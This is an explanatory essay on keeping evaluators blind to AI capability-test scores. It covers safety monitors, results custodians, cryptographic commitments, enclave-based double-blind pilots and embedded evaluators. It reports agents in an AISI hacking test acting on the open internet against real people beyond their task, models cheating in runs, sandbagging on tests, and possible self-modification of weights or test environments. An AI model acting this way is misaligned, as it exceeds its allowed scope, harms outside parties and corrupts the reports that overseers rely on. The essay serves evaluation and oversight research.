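Reading transcripts after a run ends is no longer enough. In July 2026, agents in an AISI hacking test took unauthorised action on the open internet against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* found such behaviour in 10 of 122 runs, and the investigation found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the test. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm, the team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI stopped every run within an hour.

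AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation activity could resume, with tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring meant to flag or block actions outside the task's scope.

This complicates blinding in two ways. The people who responded quickly were the ones running the test, and a strict blind would have kept them from seeing the transcripts. The incident also showed that a faulty test can be a safety problem. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the task's intended scope. A fault like that should be fixed even if fixing it breaks the blind.

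A separate safety monitor could watch every run as it happens, with the power to stop it, but take no part in elicitation or scoring. Software can do much of this work, with a person on call to answer its alerts. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that evaluators and developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor. But they find that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. People may therefore have to watch more of the runs themselves.

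Stopping a run also affects the score. If the monitor stopped 8 of the 100 runs, about the same rate as in AISI's incident, and the model solved 47 of the other 92, the score would be 47% with the stopped runs counted as failures and 51% with them left out. The monitor should therefore stop runs only for reasons written down in advance, such as contact with a system outside the test, and never because of how well the model is doing. The custodian should handle stopped runs by a rule that was also fixed in advance. Usually the safest rule would be to repeat the task under tighter controls.

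### Dividing the work

The remaining job is to judge whether each run is valid. A developer could divide the roles like this:

| Role | Sees | Decides | Does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation team | Development runs and descriptions of faults | How to fix a fault | Held-out transcripts and scores |
| Reviewers | A share of the held-out runs | Whether each run is valid | Scores, totals and the other reviewers' runs |
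| Safety monitor | Every run, live | Whether to stop a run | Nothing is hidden |
| Results custodian | Everything | Which runs to repeat, under the written rules | Nothing is hidden |

In the invented example, the review would take place after the first held-out run and before the freeze:

1. Software screens all 100 runs. It removes the scores and marks suspicious passages.
2. The custodian shuffles the runs and gives 20 to each of five reviewers.
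3. The reviewers complete the same form for every run, whether it looks like a success or a failure. They either accept the run or name a fault from the written rules and quote the passage that shows it.
4. The custodian describes each fault to the elicitation team, without saying how many runs it affected.
5. The team fixes the fault, and the custodian repeats every affected run, including any that succeeded.

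Using one form for all runs makes it harder to check unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. METR's guidelines only require evaluators to read runs that scored below the maximum, and a review limited to those runs would miss most successful cheating.

With this arrangement, the team fixes the bug that cut off the instructions, and the score rises from 47 to 50. The team learns that the bug affected at least one held-out run, but not that fixing it moved the model across the threshold.

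### What a reviewer can infer from 20 runs

Removing the scores doesn't hide the outcome of each run. In AISI's hacking tasks, for example, the model has to find a hidden string of letters and numbers, and a reviewer can often see whether it did. In the worst case, every reviewer can tell which runs succeeded.

A reviewer who counts successes in 20 randomly chosen runs can estimate the total for all 100. If the proportion of successes is p, the standard error of that estimate in percentage points is

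100 × √( p(1−p) × (1/20 − 1/100) )

or about 10 points near the middle of the scale. (The formula subtracts 1/100 because the reviewer's 20 runs are part of the total.) A reviewer with no other information would reason roughly as follows.

| Successes in 20 runs | Estimated total | Chance that the total reaches 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 40 | 15% |
| 9 | 45 | 31% |
| 10 | 50 | 50% |
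| 11 | 55 | 69% |
| 12 | 60 | 85% |
| 14 | 70 | 98.5% |

When the true total is 47, a reviewer has about a two in three chance of counting between 8 and 11 successes, which leaves the verdict uncertain. The reviewer has about a 9% chance of counting 6 or fewer, or 14 or more, and feeling almost certain of the verdict. About a fifth of those confident reviewers would be wrong. On average, a reviewer knows slightly less about the total than the elicitation team, whose development score predicts it to within about 8 points.

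The custodian could hide more by adding decoys. Each reviewer would get 20 held-out runs mixed with 20 of the same model's development runs, without knowing which were which. For each reviewer, the custodian would draw a random number from 0 to 20 and include that many successes among the decoys. A reviewer who counted 21 successes in the 40 runs would then know only that between 1 and 20 of them came from the held-out tasks. The elicitation team has already diagnosed the faults in the development runs, so the custodian could also use the decoys to check how many faults each reviewer catches. Each reviewer would have to read twice as many runs.

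A reviewer who hopes for a low total still knows which decisions lower it, as with a secret offset. A reviewer who overlooks one spurious failure lowers the score by at most a point, but five reviewers with the same hope could lower it by five if each overlooks one. Choosing reviewers with no stake in the release would help, as would having two people judge each run independently.

Splitting up the runs also makes recurring faults harder to notice. With six affected runs and five reviewers, at least one reviewer must see the cut-off instructions twice. But if a fault affects only three runs, there is about a 49% chance that they all go to different reviewers, and each of them may dismiss it as a one-off. The custodian can reduce this risk by having software search all 100 runs for any fault a reviewer reports.

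### How much can software do?

Software can search every run without revealing the total to anyone. AISI used a language model to look for cheating in whole transcripts and in individual actions. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and estimated how much the monitor missed by testing it on examples that people had found. AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

Suppose the model cheats in 14 of the 100 runs, about the rate reported for GPT-5.4. If the software catches 11 of these and wrongly flags 9 clean runs, people read 20 flagged runs instead of 100. But the other 80 still include three runs with cheating, and if all three were successes, the score is three points too high. Reading a random 20 of those 80 gives about a 58% chance of finding at least one of the three. Each reviewer would then read only eight runs, and the flagged ones would be a poor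 sample for guessing the total.

The software's verdicts still need checking. AISI's *Transect* (2026), which introduces a tool for following long runs, warns that language models can misjudge a transcript, so reviewers should look at the passages behind each label. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in their paper on the tool, add that using language models this way gives evaluators "significant analytical degrees of freedom". Changing the judging model or the definition of cheating may change the number of runs judged invalid. Transect stores the definitions in a reusable file and takes the judging model and its settings separately. A developer could lock all three before the first held-out run so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the score.

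### Small teams, talk and surprises

The arrangement needs at least seven people outside the elicitation team, counting one monitor and one custodian. Transcripts can run to hundreds of pages, and understanding them often takes subject expertise. If each run took an hour to read, 100 runs would take 100 hours, or 200 with the decoys. A large developer could probably manage this, perhaps by having the elicitation team for one model review another team's runs. A small institute might have only a few people who can follow a complicated network attack, and would want most of them for elicitation.

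Letting members of the elicitation team review runs weakens the blind. Someone who knows the results of the 60 development tasks and sees 20 held-out runs can predict the held-out total to within about 6 points, instead of 8.

Reviewers may also talk to each other. Two who compare their counts know the outcome of 40 runs and can estimate the total to within about 6 points. Four can get within 2.5 points, and all five together know it exactly. With separate decoys, pooling counts would reveal much less. But decoys don't help if a reviewer mentions one remarkable success, which may reveal more to a colleague than any count. The safety monitor could give away the result in the same way, and an emergency might force the monitor to bring in the elicitation team. The custodian can ask everyone to keep quiet but has no good way to check that they did.

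Written rules also can't cover every fault. Before the July incident, AISI had not told its agents to avoid using the internet against real people, because the need for such instructions had not been clear. A reviewer will eventually find a model doing something that no rule mentions, such as reading an answer that an earlier run left on a shared server.

The custodian could ask a small panel the question in general terms, without showing them the transcript or the number of affected runs, and apply their answer to all 100 runs. The panel would still realise that a leftover answer probably led to a success and that disallowing it would lower the score, but they would not know whether the lower score would change the verdict. Some faults, however, make sense only to people who have seen many runs side by side, and in a small organisation those people may already know the score.

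## Could a third party hold the results and reveal them later?

So far, the results custodian could have been a colleague of the elicitation team who has the same manager and is working toward the same release date. That colleague might keep the results secret but have no way to prove it. An outside body would be more credible, especially if the procedure let everyone check afterwards that nobody had changed the tasks, the setup or the score.

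### A custody procedure

In this version of the example, the outside custodian owns the pool of 160 hacking tasks. It gives the developer 60 for development and keeps the other 100. The rest could go like this:

1. The custodian and the developer agree on written rules for scoring and for invalid runs. The custodian publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the 100 tasks, the scoring software and the rules.
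2. The elicitation team tunes on its 60 tasks. The custodian makes a sealed trial run on the held-out tasks, has reviewers look for faults, and describes the faults to the team without giving any numbers.
3. The team fixes the faults and freezes its setup. It deposits a fingerprint of the model version, agent software, prompts and settings.
4. The custodian checks the setup against the fingerprint, runs the 100 tasks again and scores them. This run counts, whatever the trial run showed. The custodian immediately publishes a fingerprint of the results.
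5. Reviewers mark invalid runs, and the two sides settle any disputes under the written rules. Only the custodian knows the total.
6. At a time fixed in advance, the custodian sends the result to the elicitation team, the developer's decision-makers and any outside body entitled to it, all at once.

The fingerprints come from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one word of a prompt changes the whole string, and nobody has a practical way to build a different file with the same string. Both sides can therefore publish fingerprints without revealing what the files contain, and later show that the files are unchanged.

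There are only 101 possible totals, so a developer could learn the score before unblinding by computing the fingerprint of each one and seeing which matched. To prevent this, the custodian adds a long random string to the file before fingerprinting it and reveals the string at unblinding.

After the freeze, the team can no longer improve the model, but the two sides can still argue about which runs count. Suppose the final run gives 52 successes and reviewers flag five of them as possible cheating. The model meets the threshold of 50 unless the rules disallow at least three of the five. A developer who knew the total would know how many it needed to have thrown out to stay below the threshold.

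The developer still benefits from a low score when the total is hidden, so only the reviewers should be able to flag a run, and the developer should argue only about what a rule means. If the two sides still can't agree, a default can settle the matter. For example, the custodian could fix the flaw, rerun the task once and accept the new outcome.

The custodian should also publish how many sealed runs it has made. Otherwise a developer could commission similar tests from three custodians and show only the lowest score.

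Some results are too urgent to hold until the scheduled date. The custodian could agree in advance to alert the developer's security staff at once if a sealed run reaches, say, 70%. If no alert comes, the team can infer that the score is below 70%. But a team with a development score of 53% would already have put the chance of reaching 70% at about 2%, so it would learn almost nothing from the lack of an alert about whether the model reaches 50%.

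### The leak through the developer's servers

Developers rarely let a model's weights leave their own systems, so the custodian would normally send each task to the model over the internet. The developer's servers would receive every task and produce every answer, so anyone who can read their logs could rebuild all 100 transcripts and count the successes. The developer can promise to keep no logs, but the custodian has to trust that promise.

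The fingerprint of the setup has a similar gap. The custodian can check agent software that runs on its own machines, but it can't tell which model is answering at the other end, so a developer who wanted a low score could substitute a slightly weaker version.

Outsiders who already hold tests privately face the same problem, though they mainly want to protect the questions. ARC Prize calls one of its puzzle sets "semi-private" because it has used the set to test commercial models over the internet, which exposes the puzzles to the companies. It has kept another set fully private for its contests on Kaggle, where entrants submit code that runs without an internet connection. As in Kaggle's other competitions, entrants see scores on one hidden set during the contest, but a different set decides the final ranking.

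FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, is less private than its reputation suggests. The research institute Epoch AI produced it with funding from OpenAI. In early 2025, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that Epoch AI was withholding the solutions to about 50 problems.

| Arrangement | Who holds the questions | What the developer or entrant can see | When they can learn the score |
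|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize, commercial models | ARC Prize | Questions and answers that pass through its servers | When ARC Prize reports it, or earlier from logs |
| ARC Prize, contest | ARC Prize | Its own code, and scores on another hidden set | After the contest closes |
| FrontierMath, for OpenAI | Epoch AI and, for most problems, OpenAI | Most problems and solutions | At any time, by running those problems itself |
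| The custody procedure | The custodian | Its own setup and descriptions of faults | After the freeze and the disputes |

The ARC Prize contest comes closest to hiding results until a freeze. It works because entrants hand over their code, but frontier developers are unlikely to hand over their model weights. A custodian therefore needs a way to run a model it cannot copy on tasks the developer cannot read.

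### The "double-blind" pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial of such a method. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists four partners: Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the nonprofit auditing institute AVERI, the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software. The trial hid the model's weights from the evaluators and the test prompts from Google.

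The technical paper, *Double Blind Evals* by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), describes two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve of AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark. These prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both tests examined what the model was willing to say, so neither measured whether it had reached a capability threshold.

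The model ran on the prompts inside an enclave, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory with a key that nobody outside can read. The company that rents out the machine can't read the data, even by inspecting the memory chips.

Before a party sends anything to the enclave, it needs to know what software is running there, which it learns through attestation. During manufacture, the chipmaker burns secret numbers into the chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The chipmaker publishes a certificate for that key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, it takes a fingerprint of each layer of software before that layer runs, and the chip signs the list of fingerprints. Each party compares the list with the fingerprints of the software it has agreed to trust. Ideally, the source code is public and anyone can rebuild the software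 from it and get the same fingerprints. Otherwise, a matching list shows only that the software is unchanged, not what it does.

Trask and colleagues set out the whole process in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and scoring code.
2. One of them rents an enclave and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
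3. Both ask the enclave for its signed list of software and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions to practise with.
5. Each uploads its private material and its code, with any trade secrets in the code blacked out.
6. Each reads what it can of the other's code. A software tool confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
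7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one party or both, as they chose when they submitted the code.

### From hidden prompts to hidden results

The pilot hid the prompts and weights but not the results. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's responses, and nothing in the design kept scores from people who were still making choices about the test. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google DeepMind couldn't see the responses. That prevents results from leaking through the developer's servers, although the purpose was to protect the prompts.

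The same setup could enforce a blind on results, because the parties can choose who receives the output and could make the custodian the only recipient until the freeze. The enclave could also take over the check in step 4 of the custody procedure. If its signed list covered the weights as well as the software, it would show that the model tested was the one the developer had frozen. Trask and colleagues speculate that the setup could also catch a model that tried to alter its own weights or test environment, because the fingerprint would stop matching and the run would halt.

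An enclave can also release less information than a score. Trask and colleagues explain the principle with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each sends a balance to a program they have agreed on, which outputs only who has more and then deletes everything. A capability test could similarly output only whether the model solved at least 50 of the 100 tasks.

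It would be risky for the enclave to report only whether the score is below the threshold. In the running example, it would have reported "below the threshold" after the first run, and nobody would have seen the bug that cut off the instructions. The enclave should therefore also release the transcripts, with the scores removed, to the reviewers who check for faults. METR's protocol also requires an estimate of uncertainty. The program could supply one without revealing the score by reporting whether the whole plausible range is below the threshold.

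Some researchers want to build this role into AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can check how the chip is used. These devices could prove that a model had not exceeded a given score on an automated test, without revealing the model or its behaviour. They could also block further training of a model that had crossed a threshold. The proposal is meant for rival states, which need an inspector but would struggle to find one they all trust. Petrie and colleagues concede that detecting models trained to underperform on tests is a very difficult open problem, and hiding the results would not help solve it.

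### What the pilot did not solve

Step 6 of the pilot's process assumes that the evaluator can read the developer's code or confirm that the hidden parts are harmless. Meeting that assumption for Gemini would have meant running the model with only open-source components, which the project team judged would take too much engineering work. Some of Google's proprietary code therefore went into the enclave uninspected, which AVERI knew and accepted.

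Google also helped verify its own arrangement, since its services sign and check the attestation report. Outsiders can't rebuild all of the enclave's software because that requires private signing keys. An enclave is secure as long as the cloud provider and the chipmaker don't work together to defeat it. In the pilot, the cloud provider also owned the model, so AVERI still had to place some trust in the company it was testing. Trask and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and plan to address them. A custodian could avoid some of them by renting the enclave from a company with no stake in the model.

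Another limitation is that the pilot used a machine with a single H100 chip, whereas the largest models have more than a trillion parameters and need many chips working together. The encryption itself adds less than 5% to the computing required.

The human work took longer than the computing, and Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. That bottleneck matters less once the setup is frozen, because reviewers have only one version to check. But a sealed trial run before the freeze would need its own review, and the team would then change the software to fix any faults the reviewers found.

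Agents would be harder to test this way. A hacking task may need a whole simulated network, which would also have to run in a protected environment. A safety monitor must be able to watch the agent live, so the enclave would need a carefully limited channel to at least one person outside.

### Who could be the custodian?

A state institute is an obvious candidate to hold the results. It doesn't depend on developers' fees, and it may know details about weapons that no company should put into a test of its own. Singapore's institute has taken part in a sealed test of a commercial model. Britain's AISI rehearsed one with Anthropic in 2024, using only public material. According to Trask and colleagues, the rehearsal used the old model GPT-2 and five items from a biology dataset.

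A government may also have its own interests, for example as a customer of the developer or a backer of its national AI industry. OpenAI says the US government currently lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). That objection is weaker for custody than for evaluation, because a custodian mostly has to store tasks, run software and keep the results secret. Other experts could write the tasks and review the transcripts.

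A private auditor such as AVERI could specialise in this work and serve several developers, which would make the developers' results easier to compare. If a developer pays the auditor, it should pay a fixed fee before the sealed run so that the amount cannot depend on the score.

The custodian could also be a group of outside evaluators who work inside the company. In September 2026, the heads of several frontier AI companies promised to host such embedded evaluators. An embedded custodian could run the held-out tasks on the company's secure machines, so the weights would not have to leave and nobody would need to build an enclave. It could also check directly which model was answering.

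But the case for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies rests on letting them see more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier, during training or while the company uses the model internally. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

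GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* likewise recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear route for raising concerns. It suggests starting with how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intended. It does not include capability thresholds among these starting topics.

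Wide access suits a custodian, who has to see everything, but it would be a problem for anyone who still makes choices about elicitation or talks daily to people who do. An embedded group would therefore have to separate the staff who hold the results from those who work alongside the company's researchers.

### Would the terms allow it?

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, has proposed minimum terms for embedding. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, lists five:

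- Evaluators should be meaningfully independent. Frontier companies shouldn't own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak promptly to the company's board and publish their findings, with only limited, temporary redactions.
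- Companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

Most of these would also help a custodian, but two conflict with custody if read strictly. A custodian who seals a score for two weeks isn't communicating promptly with the board, and candid conversations with the elicitation team could leak the result. The contract could allow a short, fixed period of silence for everyone and ban discussion of the held-out runs during it. The custodian would keep the right to raise an emergency at any time.

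Actual terms have so far been narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. They plan to look for signs that models subvert efforts to align or control them or their successors. They will ask whether training rewards such subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether it would show in the models' reasoning.

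Apollo Research plans to publish two reports. Under its terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently.

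A parallel six-week pilot shows how such terms could undermine custody. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Developers usually compare a model with a capability threshold before releasing it, so a custodian bound by this rule could not announce the verdict. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take concerns directly to it. A custody contract could name a similar committee as a recipient of the result, exempt the score and the verdict from redaction, and set a date for telling the public.

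The evaluators' access can also be disputed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objecting that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

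In early December, Apollo Research's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company had intended to give and said discussions were continuing. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale think the limits could keep Apollo Research from reaching a definitive result.

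A custodian needs reliable access to the model. If the developer can narrow that access after testing has begun, it can stop a test that seems to be going badly. Before the first sealed run, the contract should specify the model, the computing budget and the number of runs. If the developer withdraws early, the custodian should announce the withdrawal.

### Are the evaluators independent enough?

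In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the forum's members meet their own first condition. Bak-Coleman argues that many belong to a single network that has grown with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. People also move between these groups and the AI companies. For example, the chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

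After that article appeared, people involved in the project pointed Bak-Coleman to the forum's 19-page independence standard, AEF-1. In a second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the standard has serious loopholes. For example, it covers evaluation staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not those who left the developer last month or are discussing a job there. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

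In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, for example, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR appears to have been open about the talks, since Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures, but the standard did not require METR to replace the evaluator.

Another gap is that the standard bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but, as Bak-Coleman points out, doesn't expressly forbid a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic still has its stake or any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the assessment.

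Bak-Coleman shows that the rules would permit conflicts of interest, but not that any conflict has changed a finding. Individual groups also have their own rules. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from the evaluation of that company, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs. Excluding everyone with a recent tie to the industry would probably leave few people who know enough about frontier models. Still, evaluators are largely writing these standards for themselves. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to its own *Governance* page.

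Evaluators' need for future access seems to be the hardest loophole to close. An evaluator whose findings embarrass a developer may not be invited back, and no disclosure form can remove that worry. A state institute that tests models by agreement with developers has the same problem. A law that required developers to use a custodian chosen by someone else would reduce the pressure.

The published fingerprints would expose any change a biased custodian made to the tasks, the rules or the recorded results. After unblinding, a second reviewer could also check the transcripts for lenient scoring. But the custodian could still break the blind without leaving a trace by privately telling the elicitation team something as brief as "you can stop now".

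Two custodians, one chosen by the developer and the other by a government institute, could each handle 50 of the held-out tasks. Neither would know the total score, but each could estimate it to within about 5 points. For example, a custodian who saw 24 successes in 50 would put the chance that the total reaches 50 at about a third. An enclave could prevent such estimates by keeping every score sealed until both custodians had signed for its release.

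## What do developers and institutes do now?

Developers publish more about who interprets test results than about what the testers knew while producing them. Anthropic and OpenAI both name the people who judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, but their policies include much less about whether the elicitation team sees the deciding scores before it stops work. A company may blind its testers under unpublished procedures, but outsiders couldn't check that it does.

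### Who judges the result?

Under the 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report on the company's current models and their safeguards. Colleagues then look for weaknesses in the method, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They approve the report before sharing it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must also give their approval if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

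The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes sure that this work gets enough resources, so the same person could influence how much elicitation the company pays for and later help judge the result. The policy's main sections don't require the company to withhold early scores from the officer or anyone else, or to use separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. If the policy contained a blinding rule, the reviewers could check compliance with it.

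It is less clear which results Anthropic would hide from its evaluators. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, so it has no public cutoff like "50 of 100 tasks". It would consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold met if AI progress had doubled in speed, or seemed about to, and automation was a plausible cause. No set of held-out tasks could show whether either condition was met. Anthropic's staff would see much of the evidence in their daily work, so a custodian could withhold little of it from them.

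In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI research threshold it was using at the time. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The medical evidence suggests that blinding matters most for subjective judgements, but here judgement has replaced the score that a custodian could have hidden. A partial blind might still be possible if experts rated samples of research work by the new model, an older model and human staff without knowing the source of each.

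At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. For automated tests, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also uses "indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI chooses beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. A custodian could compare a sealed result with such a score. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, so the details may change.

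OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the evaluations that OpenAI used to assess its thresholds in one section and "additional informational assessments" in another. A blind needs a similar division, because the custodian has to know which results to seal. But the division guards against bias only if the developer makes it before seeing any results. Suppose two hacking tests each have a cut-off of 50%, and a model scores 47% on the first and 54% on the second. A developer who already knows the scores could call the second test informational.

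Other developers may find it easier to set a numerical threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Unlike most of the others, the policies of xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Blinding evaluators to the held-out score would suit these two best, although a benchmark with a clear cut-off isn't necessarily a good measure of danger.

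### Testing that continues after the first result

Testing can continue long after people know roughly where a model stands, as it did with OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI ran more evaluations in the 25 days between warning that the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and confirming that it had. On 18 August, during that period, the company referred publicly to "preliminary evidence" about the threshold. Anyone who read its announcements knew that the decision was close, and the people running the additional tests surely did too.

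The early result doesn't seem to have pushed the verdict downwards, since OpenAI reached the conclusion less convenient for its release plans. OpenAI had also tightened its controls on the model while the question was open, which reduced the harm that a delay or a mistake could do. A strict blind would have made it harder to tighten them, because somebody has to know about a worrying early result to act on it. The custodian could have warned the security staff without telling the elicitation team, but if OpenAI had also announced the result publicly, the elicitation team would have learned of it anyway.

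Retesting only after a worrying result can still bias a series of decisions, because a flagged model may be cleared on the second test, while a wrongly cleared model isn't retested. A developer could correct for this by also running the longer round of tests on a random sample of apparently safe models.

OpenAI has since added more points at which people learn results. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes three stages in a model's life: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

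Blinding is harder when a model is reviewed repeatedly, because revealing the first result helps the team predict the next one. Suppose that, before staff start using a model, the custodian reveals that it solved 47 of 100 held-out tasks, and then tests the same model on 100 fresh tasks before release. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the team would estimate about a one in three chance that the second score reaches 50. If the custodian reused the same tasks, the team could predict the second score even better. The custodian could reveal less by telling the first reviewers only whether the model was below the threshold and keeping the score sealed until release.

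Anthropic gave an unusually frank account of smaller testing choices in its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy. It reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, partly because its teams were still refining their elicitation. It had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others that it considered stronger evidence. Some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers or keeping the best of several attempts.

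Allowing several attempts can matter a great deal. If a model has a 40% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, and a checker can recognise a correct solution, five attempts give it a 92% chance. Anthropic considered the risk of serious under-elicitation low and began to track such gaps systematically. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

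These may all have been good decisions, but knowing a score can influence choices like these, and the account doesn't record what the teams knew when they made them. A log of each change to the test, and of who had seen which results by then, would let a reviewer judge later whether known scores could have had an influence. Keeping a log would take much less effort than blinding, but it would only reveal the opportunity for bias, not remove it.

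Developers can also change the threshold itself. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had updated it four times by July. In May it revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat it had in mind. Anthropic publishes the date of each version and a comparison with the previous one, so outsiders can see which threshold was in force on a given day. To tell whether a result prompted a change, they would also need to know when the company first saw that result.

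### What Google keeps from its model teams

Google has described a practice that comes closer to a blind. According to its 2025 model cards for Gemini 2.5, evaluators outside the team that built the model ran "assurance" tests to inform release decisions. They gave the model team their main findings but not the prompts. Google said it withheld the prompts to prevent overfitting and keep the results useful for making decisions.

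This arrangement hides the questions but gives the model team a summary of the results, so the team could still learn whether its model had done well or badly. A secret offset would hide the results and leave the questions visible. The assurance tests also examined whether the model followed Google's content rules. The developer wants the model team to fix any violations those tests reveal, whereas a test of dangerous ability is supposed to measure the model at its strongest.

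At Google, one group holds the test material and another improves the model, which shows that a large developer can separate the two roles. To blind the second group to results, the evaluators would have to give it descriptions of faults instead of findings about performance. Google DeepMind's "double-blind" pilot also hid the prompts but not the scores.

### When outsiders learn the result

Under the custody procedure, everyone entitled to the result would receive it at the same time. Under developers' current arrangements, the company receives it first. Anthropic commits to sending a Risk Report to outside reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Those comments could appear up to 37 days after the board received the report, by which time the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already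 made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the outside review before the board's.

The company must hold such a review only if a report covers a model that has reached the AI research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The trust can also ask for one. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and their income shouldn't depend entirely on companies like it. They receive a nearly complete version of the report and can criticise its reasoning. By then the elicitation team has finished its work, and the reviewers can question its choices only if the report records them.

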